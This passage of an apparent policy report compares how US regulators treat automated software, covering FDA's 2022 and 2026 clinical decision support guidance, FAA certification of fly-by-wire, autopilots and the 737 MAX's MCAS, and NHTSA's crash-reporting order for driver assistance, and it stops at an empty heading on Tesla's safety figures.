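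In its 2022 guidance, FDA held that a program failed the recommendation condition if it gave one specific diagnosis or treatment, because it was then directing the clinician instead of supporting a decision. A list of options passed, even if ranked by priority. A risk score for a particular disease counted as a specific output and failed, as did any software for time-critical decisions. The guidance survives in a transcript by the consultancy Innolitics, *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), whose heading gives the wrong year.

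FDA's reason was automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. A clinician may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because the software gave no prompt. FDA argued that the bias may be more likely when the software offers a single answer, because the user is less inclined to look at other information, and that it increases under time pressure. The only work it cited for this was a 2004 aeronautics conference paper by M. L. Cummings on time-critical decision systems, which is weak support for a rule that depended on whether clinicians see one option or several.

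Some critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that FDA had imposed conditions with no basis in the statute and was holding back useful products, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The wording of the Act partly supports them. FDA's best answer is that Congress also required that clinicians not rely primarily on the software, and a program that issues instructions may make such reliance more likely.

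### The January 2026 revision

The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and re-issued it on 29 January with a minor correction. Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) called the updates incremental, while FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* described the new reading of the recommendation condition as perhaps the most significant change and "a bit confusing".

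The confusion arises because FDA has kept its interpretation but does not always enforce it. A program that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment still fails the recommendation condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate, and the program meets the other three conditions, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules.

Some summaries blur the line between software that is not legally a device and devices for which FDA chooses not to enforce the rules. The law firm AGG's note *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* reports that a tool predicting cardiovascular risk from ordinary clinical data can qualify as non-device software. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a March 2026 presentation by FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), instead describes the tool as legally a device because it meets every condition for non-device status except the one on recommendations.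 The maker avoids the device rules under either reading, but under the officials' reading this lasts only as long as FDA keeps its enforcement policy, as with wellness products that refer to a disease.

FDA also removed the passage that linked automation bias to single answers. It kept the warning about time pressure but moved it to the review condition, reasoning that a hurried clinician cannot properly check the basis for a recommendation. This makes little difference to urgent software. Software that alerts clinicians to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was a device under the 2022 text and remains one that FDA intends to oversee. The new leniency does not cover urgent tools either, because they fail the review condition. A program that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular events can therefore escape enforcement, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

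FDA made these changes without first asking for comments, using its "Level 2" procedure, which it reserves for existing practices and minor changes of policy. A decision to stop enforcing the device rules against a class of diagnostic and treatment software is hard to describe as either. The 2022 text had at least gone through two public drafts, although the final version departed from them.

FDA withdrew its guidance on how to evaluate medical software clinically the day after the revision, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. The agency still refers developers to the version published by an international forum of device regulators.

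### One tool under both texts

Suppose a radiologist examines a scan and writes down the findings. A program compares them with a clinical guideline and drafts the summary of the report, including one specific diagnostic recommendation. The radiologist then reviews, revises and signs the report. FDA's 2026 text uses almost exactly this tool as an example. The 2022 text has no matching example, but its wording is clear about how the tool would be treated.

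| Condition | 2022 text | January 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Passes, because the program reads the radiologist's words and not the image | Passes for the same reason |
| Information | Passes, because a radiology report and a clinical guideline are medical information | Passes for the same reason |
| Recommendation | Fails, because the program gives a specific diagnostic output | Fails, but FDA does not enforce if only one option is clinically appropriate |
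| Review | Passes if the radiologist can see the basis for the recommendation and has time to check it | Passes on the same terms |
| Result | A device, subject to enforcement | A device in law, without enforcement |

To help software meet the review condition, FDA recommends that its maker state the program's purpose and intended users, identify the inputs, and describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm. FDA also recommends that the program flag missing or unusual patient information.

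Small changes to the tool would change how FDA treats it. If it also measured something in the image, it would fail the data condition, and FDA would enforce the device rules. If it drew on sources that nobody could verify, it would fail the information condition. If it advised whether to start a drug for a suspected stroke, it would fail the review condition because the decision is urgent. If it offered a ranked list of possible diagnoses instead of a single diagnosis, it would pass all four conditions under either text and would not be a device.

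### What FDA stops learning

When the device rules no longer cover a product, its maker is freed from the same duties as the maker of a low-risk wellness product, from review before sale to injury reports. The maker also does not have to tell FDA when it corrects a dangerous fault or withdraws the product. Hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries only when they involve devices, so their duty to report ends for that product too. Where FDA merely declines to enforce the device rules, all these duties still exist in law.

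Lee and colleagues could calculate a recall rate for AI-enabled devices because they had both a count of recalled products and a list of authorised ones. FDA has neither for decision software outside the device rules, because nobody has to report failures or list the products. Researchers therefore have no comparable record for testing whether unreviewed decision tools fail more often than reviewed ones.

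Some oversight continues elsewhere. The Cures Act excludes electronic patient records only if they belong to a system certified under a separate federal programme for health information technology. Congress attached no such condition to data-transfer software or decision support. During the 2011 rulemaking, one commenter proposed a dedicated system for complaints about health software, and FDA answered that it had no plans for one specifically for data systems.

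The FDA can bring excluded software back under the device rules. For software that handles patient records, data transfer or decision support, it must first find that a function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, and it must give notice and take comments. It would have to make that finding without injury reports from the software's makers.

### Whether review by clinicians is enough

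The main reply to these worries is that a clinician checks everything the software produces. The Act excludes software only if such checking is possible, and in many of FDA's examples a professional reviews, revises and finalises the output. The clinician also has information about the patient that the program lacks.

This protects patients better when clinicians can check the software's output. The radiologist in the example above can do that more easily than one judging a program's marks on a mammogram, because the findings are the radiologist's own and the guideline is published. Anyone can see whether the recommendation follows from them. Risk predictions are much harder to check. Another program on the list of tools for which FDA does not enforce its requirements estimates a patient's chance of dying within a year of a lung transplant. If it puts the risk at 10% and the patient dies,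 the surgeon cannot tell whether the estimate was wrong.

Automation bias also weakens the check that the reply depends on. Suppose a program gives a wrong recommendation in a share *e* of cases and clinicians catch a share *c* of these errors. Errors then get through in a share *e*(1 − *c*) of cases. If *e* is 2% and *c* is 90%, that is 2 in every 1,000 cases. If clinicians come to trust the program and catch only 70%, it is 6 in every 1,000, although the program has not changed. Makers can estimate *e* by testing the software alone, but *c* depends on how people behave in a busy clinic. FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests, but once a product is outside the device rules, those rules do not require anyone to measure *c* after sale. Nobody has to tell other clinics using the same program when a doctor catches an error, either.

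Defenders of the 2026 change can also argue that the 2022 text pushed makers towards artificial lists of options. If a patient's condition had one sensible treatment, a program that named only that treatment was a device, while a program that added two poor alternatives could avoid device status. The extra options waste the clinician's time and might cause harm if someone picks one. They also do little against automation bias, since a busy clinician can take the first item on a ranked list. This is a good argument against using the number of options as a stand-in for safety, but a weaker one for ending enforcement, because FDA could have dropped the distinction and overseen both kinds of program.

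The revision still leaves developers an incentive to offer a list instead of a single answer. A program that offers a list and meets the other conditions falls outside the device definition, whereas FDA has only promised not to enforce the rules against one that gives a single answer.

The new policy also depends on someone deciding that only one option is clinically appropriate, and in practice the maker decides first. FDA's own examples apply this condition loosely. One is a treatment plan for cognitive impairment that accounts for the patient's preferences, which would hardly matter if only one plan were reasonable. Another is a program that sends people with chronic back pain either to conservative care or to a surgeon, a choice on which competent doctors may well differ. If makers read the condition as loosely as these examples suggest, it will exclude few tools that meet the other three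 conditions.

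## Autopilots and flight-control software

Unlike the FDA, which made much clinical software routine by withdrawing requirements, the FAA has usually made flight-control software routine by writing them, first in special conditions for one aircraft model and later in the general standards. New software on the Boeing 737 MAX entered service without either step, and two of the aircraft crashed.

An airline cannot carry passengers in a new aircraft design until the FAA has issued a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets the agency's airworthiness standards. When a novel feature calls for a special condition, that condition must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the general standards. According to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), the FAA has come to rely more on special conditions because flight-deck automation and electronic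 flight controls are changing so quickly.

### The Airbus A320's special conditions

On a conventional airliner, mechanical linkages carry the pilots' movements to the hydraulic machinery that moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail. On the Airbus A320, the pilot moves a small side stick and computers send electronic signals to that machinery, an arrangement known as fly-by-wire. Airbus kept mechanical control only for the rudder and for the trim of the horizontal tail, the setting that holds the nose at a steady pitch. It submitted the A320 for certification in 1984. The FAA proposed special conditions for the aircraft in October 1987, took comments, and put the final version into effect on 15 December 1988, the day it planned to issue the US certificate.

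One mismatch concerned the loss of normal electrical power. The general rule referred to a period of at least five minutes, but the A320's flight controls need electricity throughout a flight. The special condition required Airbus to show that, after losing normal power, the aircraft could fly for 30 minutes in cloud and then continue in clear weather to a safe landing, even on the longest flight for which Airbus sought approval. If normal power fails, a small turbine drops into the airstream and powers a generator, and batteries run the controls for the seven seconds or so before the generator starts.

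In its Federal Register response to comments, the FAA rejected a request for an independent mechanical back-up for the whole control system. It cited the record of fly-by-wire in military aircraft, on the space shuttle, and in secondary controls such as flaps and brakes on civil aircraft. It added that the mechanical rudder and trim already gave the pilots some control without the computers. Another commenter wanted to drop the condition on hydraulic power, arguing that existing rules covered it. The FAA kept the condition because the A320 used two powered actuators where other recent large airliners used three, and made up the difference with computers and sensors that detect faults. Since the safety of the hydraulics now depended partly on the electronics, the FAA wanted stronger evidence about the electronics.

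These conditions specified which failures the aircraft had to survive and let Airbus choose how. The conditions and the reasoning behind them were public, but the conditions applied only to the A320.

### A general standard for autopilots

The FAA had general rules for autopilots long before 2006, but they had become outdated as the equipment changed. They covered the autopilot and the position of a switch for the flight director, which displays steering cues for the pilot, but not autothrust, which controls engine power, or how it worked with the other two. The FAA replaced them with a single standard, which it explained in the Federal Register's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006).

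Several accidents led to the change. In April 1994 an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya in Japan, killing 264 people, partly because the crew's actions conflicted with the autopilot's. In November 1995 an American Airlines MD-80 descended too low, clipped trees and landed short of the runway. In July 1996 an American Airlines MD-11 was descending on autopilot when the captain told the first officer to slow the descent. The aircraft pitched sharply, injuring four people. US accident investigators asked the FAA to require autopilots that prevent such upsets when a pilot moves the controls by hand, and an audible warning when an aircraft pitches or banks beyond the autopilot's limits.

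The new standard addresses autopilots that change mode by themselves, jolt the aircraft dangerously when they disengage, protect poorly against flying too fast or too slow, or create hazards when a pilot overrides them. It also aligned US and European requirements, which spared manufacturers some duplicate work.

The FAA calculated that the rule would be worth its cost if it prevented seven accidents in 34 years, and conceded that the changes might not have prevented the earlier accidents. Investigators had asked for the audible warning on existing airliners as well as new ones, but the rule applies only to new designs and some changes to old ones.

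Autopilots thus became routine in the sense that a manufacturer could know in advance what it had to prove, without negotiating terms for each model, though it had to prove more than before. Other parts of fly-by-wire technology stayed under special scrutiny for much longer. The same day's Federal Register contains special conditions for another aircraft, in which the FAA again replaced the general rule on electrical failure, more than seventeen years after doing so for the A320.

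### What MCAS did

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient version of the A320 and decided to put larger engines on its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. It mounted the engines higher and further forward to keep them clear of the ground. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In a high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots felt the control column become lighter when its resistance should have changed smoothly.

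Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computer. When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack in certain conditions, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the large movable surface on the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had already used a version of MCAS on a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. The two versions differed greatly, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

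| Feature | Air Force tanker | 737 MAX as certified |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors in use | At least two | One at a time, although the aircraft had two |
| Movement of the stabilizer | Once per activation, with limited power | Up to 2.5 degrees, repeatedly |
| How pilots could stop it | Pull back on the control column | Carry out the procedure for a runaway stabilizer |

Boeing first designed the 737 version of MCAS for high speeds and for manoeuvres that airline passengers rarely experience, and limited it to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly when close to stalling at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

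The larger limit made safety depend more on how quickly pilots reacted. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second for a pilot to notice a fault and three more to respond. Boeing assumed that airline pilots would also respond within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so a false activation would move it 1.08 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing expected pilots to overcome without difficulty. If the pilots did not respond, the stabilizer would move the full 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds, and MCAS could later activate again.

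After the crashes, the FAA asked a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine the certification. The team's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found no studies to support the reaction times in the FAA's guidance. The three-second figure dates back decades, to a time when crews constantly watched the autopilot. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected a problem. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing cited the test in internal documents for years but did not tell the FAA. Driver assistance in cars similarly assumes that a person will take over in time.

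Boeing's safety analysis did not keep up with the design either. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk analysis of the MCAS software for any version after the one that worked only at high speed. Boeing regarded high speed as the critical case and saw no need to revise the analysis when it extended the software to low speeds. It also concluded that several false activations would be no worse than one, because it assumed the pilots would restore the trim after each.

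The reviewers also said that Boeing had used a non-standard calculation to meet the safety rule for one kind of MCAS failure. Boeing rated the failure "hazardous", which meant that its probability could be no higher than 1 in 10 million. Boeing then multiplied the probability of the system failing by 1 in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be flying in a particular part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres, so the system's own probability of failing only had to be below 1 in 10,000. That factor gives little assurance if a faulty sensor can trigger the software during an ordinary departure, as one did on both accident flights.

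### The changed product rule

Boeing did not need a new type certificate for the 737 MAX because the changed product rule lets a manufacturer apply to amend an existing one. Changed parts, and parts affected by the changes, must normally meet the latest standards, while the rest can stay under the older ones. The manufacturer can also keep an older standard for a changed part if the change is not significant, or if meeting the latest one would be impractical or add little to safety.

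The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth derivative of that design. The MAX had to meet a mixture of rules in force at different times between 1967 and Boeing's application. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, and that the rule worked well for separate changes but poorly for their combined effects. The guidance on which changes require a new certificate focused on large structural alterations and did not count new software, or a new role for the pilots, as substantial.

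The rule also required reassessment only of the parts that a change affected. The 737's angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous model, and none of the changes affected them, so the rule did not require their reassessment. But MCAS depended on their readings, and a bad reading could now cause it to move the tail. The reviewers recommended that certification also cover the parts that affect a change.

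Boeing cited safety when it asked for exceptions from some current rules so that the 737 MAX could keep older standards. It argued that differences from the previous 737 might confuse pilots moving from one model to the other. This assumed that MAX pilots would have flown the previous 737, but some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed had gone straight to the MAX.

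Even the 2006 autopilot standard gave less assurance than it seemed to. According to the Boeing aircraft's official data sheet, the whole aircraft met the standard without exceptions, but the autopilot did not disconnect when the stick shaker, which warns pilots of an approaching stall, went off. The reviewers could not work out how Boeing had shown compliance and recommended that the FAA re-examine it.

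### How Boeing described the software

The 737 already had a speed trim system, which adjusted the stabilizer automatically. Boeing's internal records from 2013, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published or described, show staff discussing whether to present MCAS as part of that system. A Boeing database entry dated 21 May reads, "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". It listed changes to manuals, training and maintenance documents, and recommended looking into dropping the MCAS name and describing the function as "revised speed trim".

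According to an email of 7 June, Boeing staff would keep the name MCAS internally but describe the system to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. They were concerned that if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They put the plan to a Boeing employee authorised to do certification work for the FAA, who agreed to it.

Boeing had designed the MAX so that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to it without simulator training. On 30 March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and an official who did not know of the redesign agreed. The committee could not establish whether the pilot himself knew of the redesign.

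Boeing denied hiding anything, and its lawyer told the committee in September 2020 that employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS by name to regulators and customers and had called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had given the FAA information about MCAS, sometimes describing it as new, and that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. No senior managers attended the 2013 meeting. These points weaken any claim that Boeing concealed the software's existence, but the reason given in the records for the description is still the wish to avoid scrutiny.

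That description mattered because the FAA looks most closely at what is new. Besides special conditions, it uses issue papers, which record how the agency and a manufacturer settle which rules apply and how to prove compliance. The 737 MAX had 88 issue papers, none specifically about MCAS. Some Boeing engineers did not regard MCAS as novel, partly because the tanker already had it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review disagreed because MCAS used the stabilizer to change how the control column felt, a purpose that the regulations had never addressed. The reviewers thought that the FAA would probably have required an issue paper if its staff had known the details. They thought the paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

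They also recommended that the FAA get directly involved whenever a manufacturer uses a control surface in a novel way, and that it write special conditions if the rules are inadequate. The A320 had gone through this process three decades earlier.

### Delegation at Boeing

US aviation agencies have let private individuals examine and test aircraft on their behalf since the 1920s. In 2005 the FAA set up the current programme, which lets an approved company run its own unit of staff authorised to do this work. According to Elias, the agency argues that delegating routine tasks frees its own engineers for safety-critical and novel ones. This works only if the FAA knows which tasks are novel, and it depends heavily on the manufacturer to tell it.

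At the start of the 737 MAX project, the FAA delegated 35 of 93 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. In April 2015 the FAA had decided to retain approval of the stabilizer safety analysis, which covered MCAS, but in December 2016 it accepted Boeing's latest version and delegated the approval to Boeing. It certified the aircraft three months later.

Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had 45, 24 of them engineers. Two technical staff covered each Boeing aircraft programme. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs that Boeing had unduly pressured its authorised staff. Boeing's procedures required them to try to settle a problem inside the company before taking it to the FAA's specialists.

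In December 2015 one of Boeing's authorised representatives asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS. In June 2016 an adviser asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong, and a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, no rule specifically required Boeing to pass such concerns to the FAA, and Boeing did not do so. Delegation gave the checking to people who knew the aircraft better than the regulator did, but it did not ensure that their doubts reached anyone independent of the company.

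### The crashes and the reviews

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor had triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots tried to keep the nose up. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, when an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit helped the crew by telling them to cut electrical power to the stabilizer. The captain left that step out of the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it.

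The FAA responded nine days after the crash with an emergency order that told pilots how to handle a runaway stabilizer but did not mention MCAS. Boeing described the software to airlines three days later. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, again after a false sensor reading, killing all 157 people on board. The two crashes killed 346 passengers and crew. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after every other civil aviation authority had done so, and approved its return with new software and training in November 2020.

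The Joint Authorities Technical Review put much of the blame on the FAA's "inadequate awareness" of MCAS. Because of this and its limited involvement in certifying the software, the agency could not judge independently whether Boeing's proposed work was good enough. Information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, in several documents sent to groups that did not talk to each other. Boeing had not updated the certification plans when it extended the software to low speeds. The reviewers believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. They accepted delegation, which most aviation authorities use, provided that the regulator stays engaged.

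The US transport department's own panel, the Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, took a more favourable view. Its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the process and that the FAA had chosen its level of involvement appropriately. The report stressed that the FAA had kept approval of the flight control system for several years before delegating it, and that the FAA and Boeing had both tested MCAS in flight. It warned against dismantling delegation and pointed out that the US airline fatality rate had fallen from 80.9 to 0.6 per 100 million passengers between 1996 and 2019.

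The panel also asked a wide range of experts whether a new type certificate would have led to closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft, and reported that all of them said no. A new certificate would have made Boeing prove again that the unchanged parts were sound, but might well not have made anyone look harder at MCAS. The experts' answer does not contradict the international team, which asked instead what the FAA would have done had its engineers known how MCAS worked.

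The international team and the panel do disagree about the FAA's level of involvement, and the team has the stronger evidence. It spent two weeks going through Boeing's compliance documents and identified what was missing from them. The panel described its task as collaborative rather than investigative, and much of its case is that people followed the rules. The FAA's own draft review after the first crash also found gaps in the information Boeing gave the agency, but no breach of the regulations. Boeing could therefore comply with the rules while the FAA lacked key facts, which is a reason to doubt the rules.

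The panel itself asked for substantial changes. It wanted manufacturers to run safety management systems, which are formal company-wide procedures for finding and reducing risks. It noted that existing guidelines recommended considering human factors when a system was new, complex or integrated with others. It proposed requiring that analysis for every safety-critical function involved in a change, whether or not the function had been labelled new.

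### The 2020 law and its later history

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. According to Elias, the law prohibits interfering with a company's authorised staff, including by putting undue pressure on them or giving them conflicting work. It requires extensive changes to the delegation programme and the FAA's oversight of it. Manufacturers must adopt safety management systems, and the FAA must update its requirements on how pilots interact with cockpit systems. The law also addresses changed products and safety assessments of aircraft systems.

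In 2018 Congress told the FAA to streamline certification and reduce delays, partly by making full use of delegation. The 2020 law repealed two significant provisions of that policy. It kept delegation but restored more of the FAA's oversight of the companies' staff.

The 2024 act that renewed the FAA's powers reauthorised parts of the 2020 law and commissioned an independent study of type certification. The FAA later testified that Congress had also added annual training for companies' authorised staff.

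In 2026 attention returned to the speed of certification. The Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act, a bipartisan bill, would require the FAA to publish a certification plan and expected timescales for advanced air mobility aircraft, including electric aircraft that take off vertically. Inman, Fischer and colleagues (2026) note in *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* that the process has historically taken years. According to congress.wiki's summary, *Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act* (2026), the FAA would also have to revise its guidance on delegation and turn recurring issue papers into stable policy where appropriate. Blue Sky News' *NBAA praises legislation strengthening aviation certification* reported that business aviation's trade association welcomed the prospect of "clearer delegation of routine tasks".

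Turning issue papers into policy would extend the FAA's approach to autopilots, and manufacturers would again know in advance what they had to prove. But it would help only with questions someone had already raised, and nobody had raised one about MCAS in an issue paper. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 22 July 2026, according to AVweb's *Congress Targets AAM Certification Timelines* (2026). The bill was still before Congress in early August.

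## Driver assistance in cars

No US agency approves a car before it goes on sale. The maker certifies that its vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks them once they are in use. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, describes this as a basic difference from Europe. A car with new steering software needs no government certificate as long as the maker calls the software assistance and a human driver stays responsible, whereas a new airliner needs one from the FAA, even if the manufacturer's own staff did much of the checking.

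Driver assistance therefore began with routine treatment. Special scrutiny came years later, after fatal crashes, and NHTSA has since relaxed part of it.

### How the declared level decides the rules

NHTSA sorts driving software by a scale from the engineering body SAE, which NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) restates. Level 1 software helps with either steering or speed. Level 2 software can control both at once, but the driver must remain "fully and continuously engaged". At Level 3 the car does all the driving in some conditions, and the driver must take over when the car signals. Level 4 software drives within set limits without a human ready to take over, and Level 5 software does so everywhere. NHTSA calls Levels 1 and 2 driver assistance and Levels 3 to 5 automated driving.

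The scale describes how the maker has divided the work between software and driver, not how well the software drives. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can handle many situations for long periods, yet it counts as Level 2 because Tesla tells drivers to supervise it. The order also treats a prototype as automated if its maker intends the finished system to be automated. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that FSD will soon make all Teslas fully autonomous, so FSD might already count as automated under a strict reading of the order, but NHTSA's investigators describe it as driver assistance.

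The driver-assistance label has consequences after a crash. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 ran into a house in Texas and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he was using driver assistance, and NHTSA opened an investigation (TechSpot, *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*, 2026). The sheriff's office later arrested him on a manslaughter charge (Global News, *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home*, 2026).

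The label also determines which new rules apply. NHTSA is dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal, but only for fully automated vehicles (Claims Journal, *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles*, 2026). The administration is also working on safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026).

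Automatic emergency braking, one kind of driver assistance, has become routine the way autopilots did, through a general standard. NHTSA has made it compulsory on new cars, although the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced more time to comply.

### Fatal crashes and the reporting order

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S running Autopilot, the company's older assistance system, hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. Another NHTSA investigation, opened in 2021 after a series of Teslas hit emergency vehicles, led to a recall in 2023, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2026). Tesla carried out the recall by sending the cars a software update meant to better detect when drivers stopped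 paying attention and alert them. NHTSA is now examining whether that fix was enough.

Before 2021, NHTSA's sources of timely reports on crashes involving driver assistance were limited and varied by manufacturer, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). Manufacturers had to send it quarterly reports on some deaths and injuries, but only after someone had claimed a defect, and the reports did not identify cars with driver assistance.

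In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report serious crashes in which Level 2 or automated driving software was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. This Standing General Order rests on the agency's power to demand information, and it sets no standard for how software must drive. A company that fails to report faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

In October 2024, four crash reports prompted NHTSA to investigate how FSD performs in glare, fog and dust. The investigation covers about 2.4 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes in such conditions, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the software did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or warned the driver only just before impact. NHTSA moved the investigation to a more advanced stage in March 2026.

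Tesla reported the November 2023 fatal crash on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the detection system the next day. The timing suggests that having to report a crash can push a company to fix its cause, although the sequence could be a coincidence. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

Courts provide another check on carmakers. In 2025 a jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a Florida crash in which a car on Autopilot killed a 22-year-old woman and badly injured her boyfriend. The jury assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and the rest to the driver, so the driver's duty to supervise did not free Tesla from liability. Tesla has appealed, and it has settled several similar cases on undisclosed terms. In December 2025 a California judge ruled that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively, according to a news report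 cited in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026).

### The crashes that makers no longer report

NHTSA amended the order in April 2025, effective 16 June. The agency's chief counsel said the aim was to let makers of autonomous vehicles "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process" (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025).

The largest change for ordinary drivers concerns Level 2. A company no longer has to report a crash in which a vehicle was towed but nobody died or went to hospital, no vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, and no airbag opened. The table gives the rules since June 2025, assuming the software was on within 30 seconds of the crash.

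| Most serious result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag opening, or a vulnerable road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | No longer reported | Report within five days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Not required | Report the following month |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, when the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle | Not required | Report the following month |
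| Damage of $1,000 or less, when another vehicle hit the automated one | Not required | No longer reported |

The wording on vulnerable road users also became narrower. The old order covered crashes that "involved" one, while the new order covers only crashes in which one is struck. If a car swerves around a cyclist and hits a parked van, the crash could therefore no longer be reported.

Companies now have five days, instead of one, to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA explains in *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) that the one-day limit forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. NHTSA also dropped duplicate reports and the monthly notices that there was nothing to report. It estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319, partly because they have become quicker at it.

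These savings seem to do little harm, but losing the reports of tow-away crashes is harder to defend. NHTSA reasons that automated vehicles deserve more oversight because their software has more control. That is true of each vehicle, but a Level 2 system depends on a driver who may have stopped paying attention, and millions of people own one. Crashes without casualties can also reveal a fault before it kills someone. At most three of the nine crashes in the visibility investigation injured or killed anyone. Some of the others may have set off an airbag and would still have to be reported today, but a pattern of milder crashes could take longer to notice.

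Consumer Reports makes a related objection in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. The consumer group wanted NHTSA to strengthen the programme before scaling back any requirements.

### Washington in 2026

The amended order runs for three years from April 2025. NHTSA had announced that it would propose a permanent version, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*. In May 2026, however, it was still relying on the order and seeking a three-year extension of its clearance to collect the data. Most of the 14 public comments supported the extension, and many asked for changes. NHTSA left the order unchanged, saying it had struck the right balance.

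In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA, asking it to collect the number of vehicles each company has on the road, the miles they travel, the types of road and the data behind any public safety claim. The order counts crashes but not miles, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from it. If one company reports 100 crashes and another reports 10, the first may have worse software or ten times as many cars on the road. The senators also objected that Tesla routinely redacts details of its crashes as confidential. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the description of the crash.

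According to the senators, NHTSA has said it designed the order to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. That is a fair account of the order, but the senators mention no other federal programme that allows such comparisons.

In September 2026 a congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after footage emerged of 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). The 2023 recall was supposed to improve that monitoring.

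NHTSA has meanwhile kept opening investigations. One began in October 2025 and covers about 2.9 million Teslas over traffic violations with FSD engaged, such as driving through red lights, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Another began in September 2026 and concerns comma.ai, whose openpilot software adds driver assistance to existing cars. It involves five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people and injured 11, according to Lambert's *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (2026).

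### Tesla's safety figures

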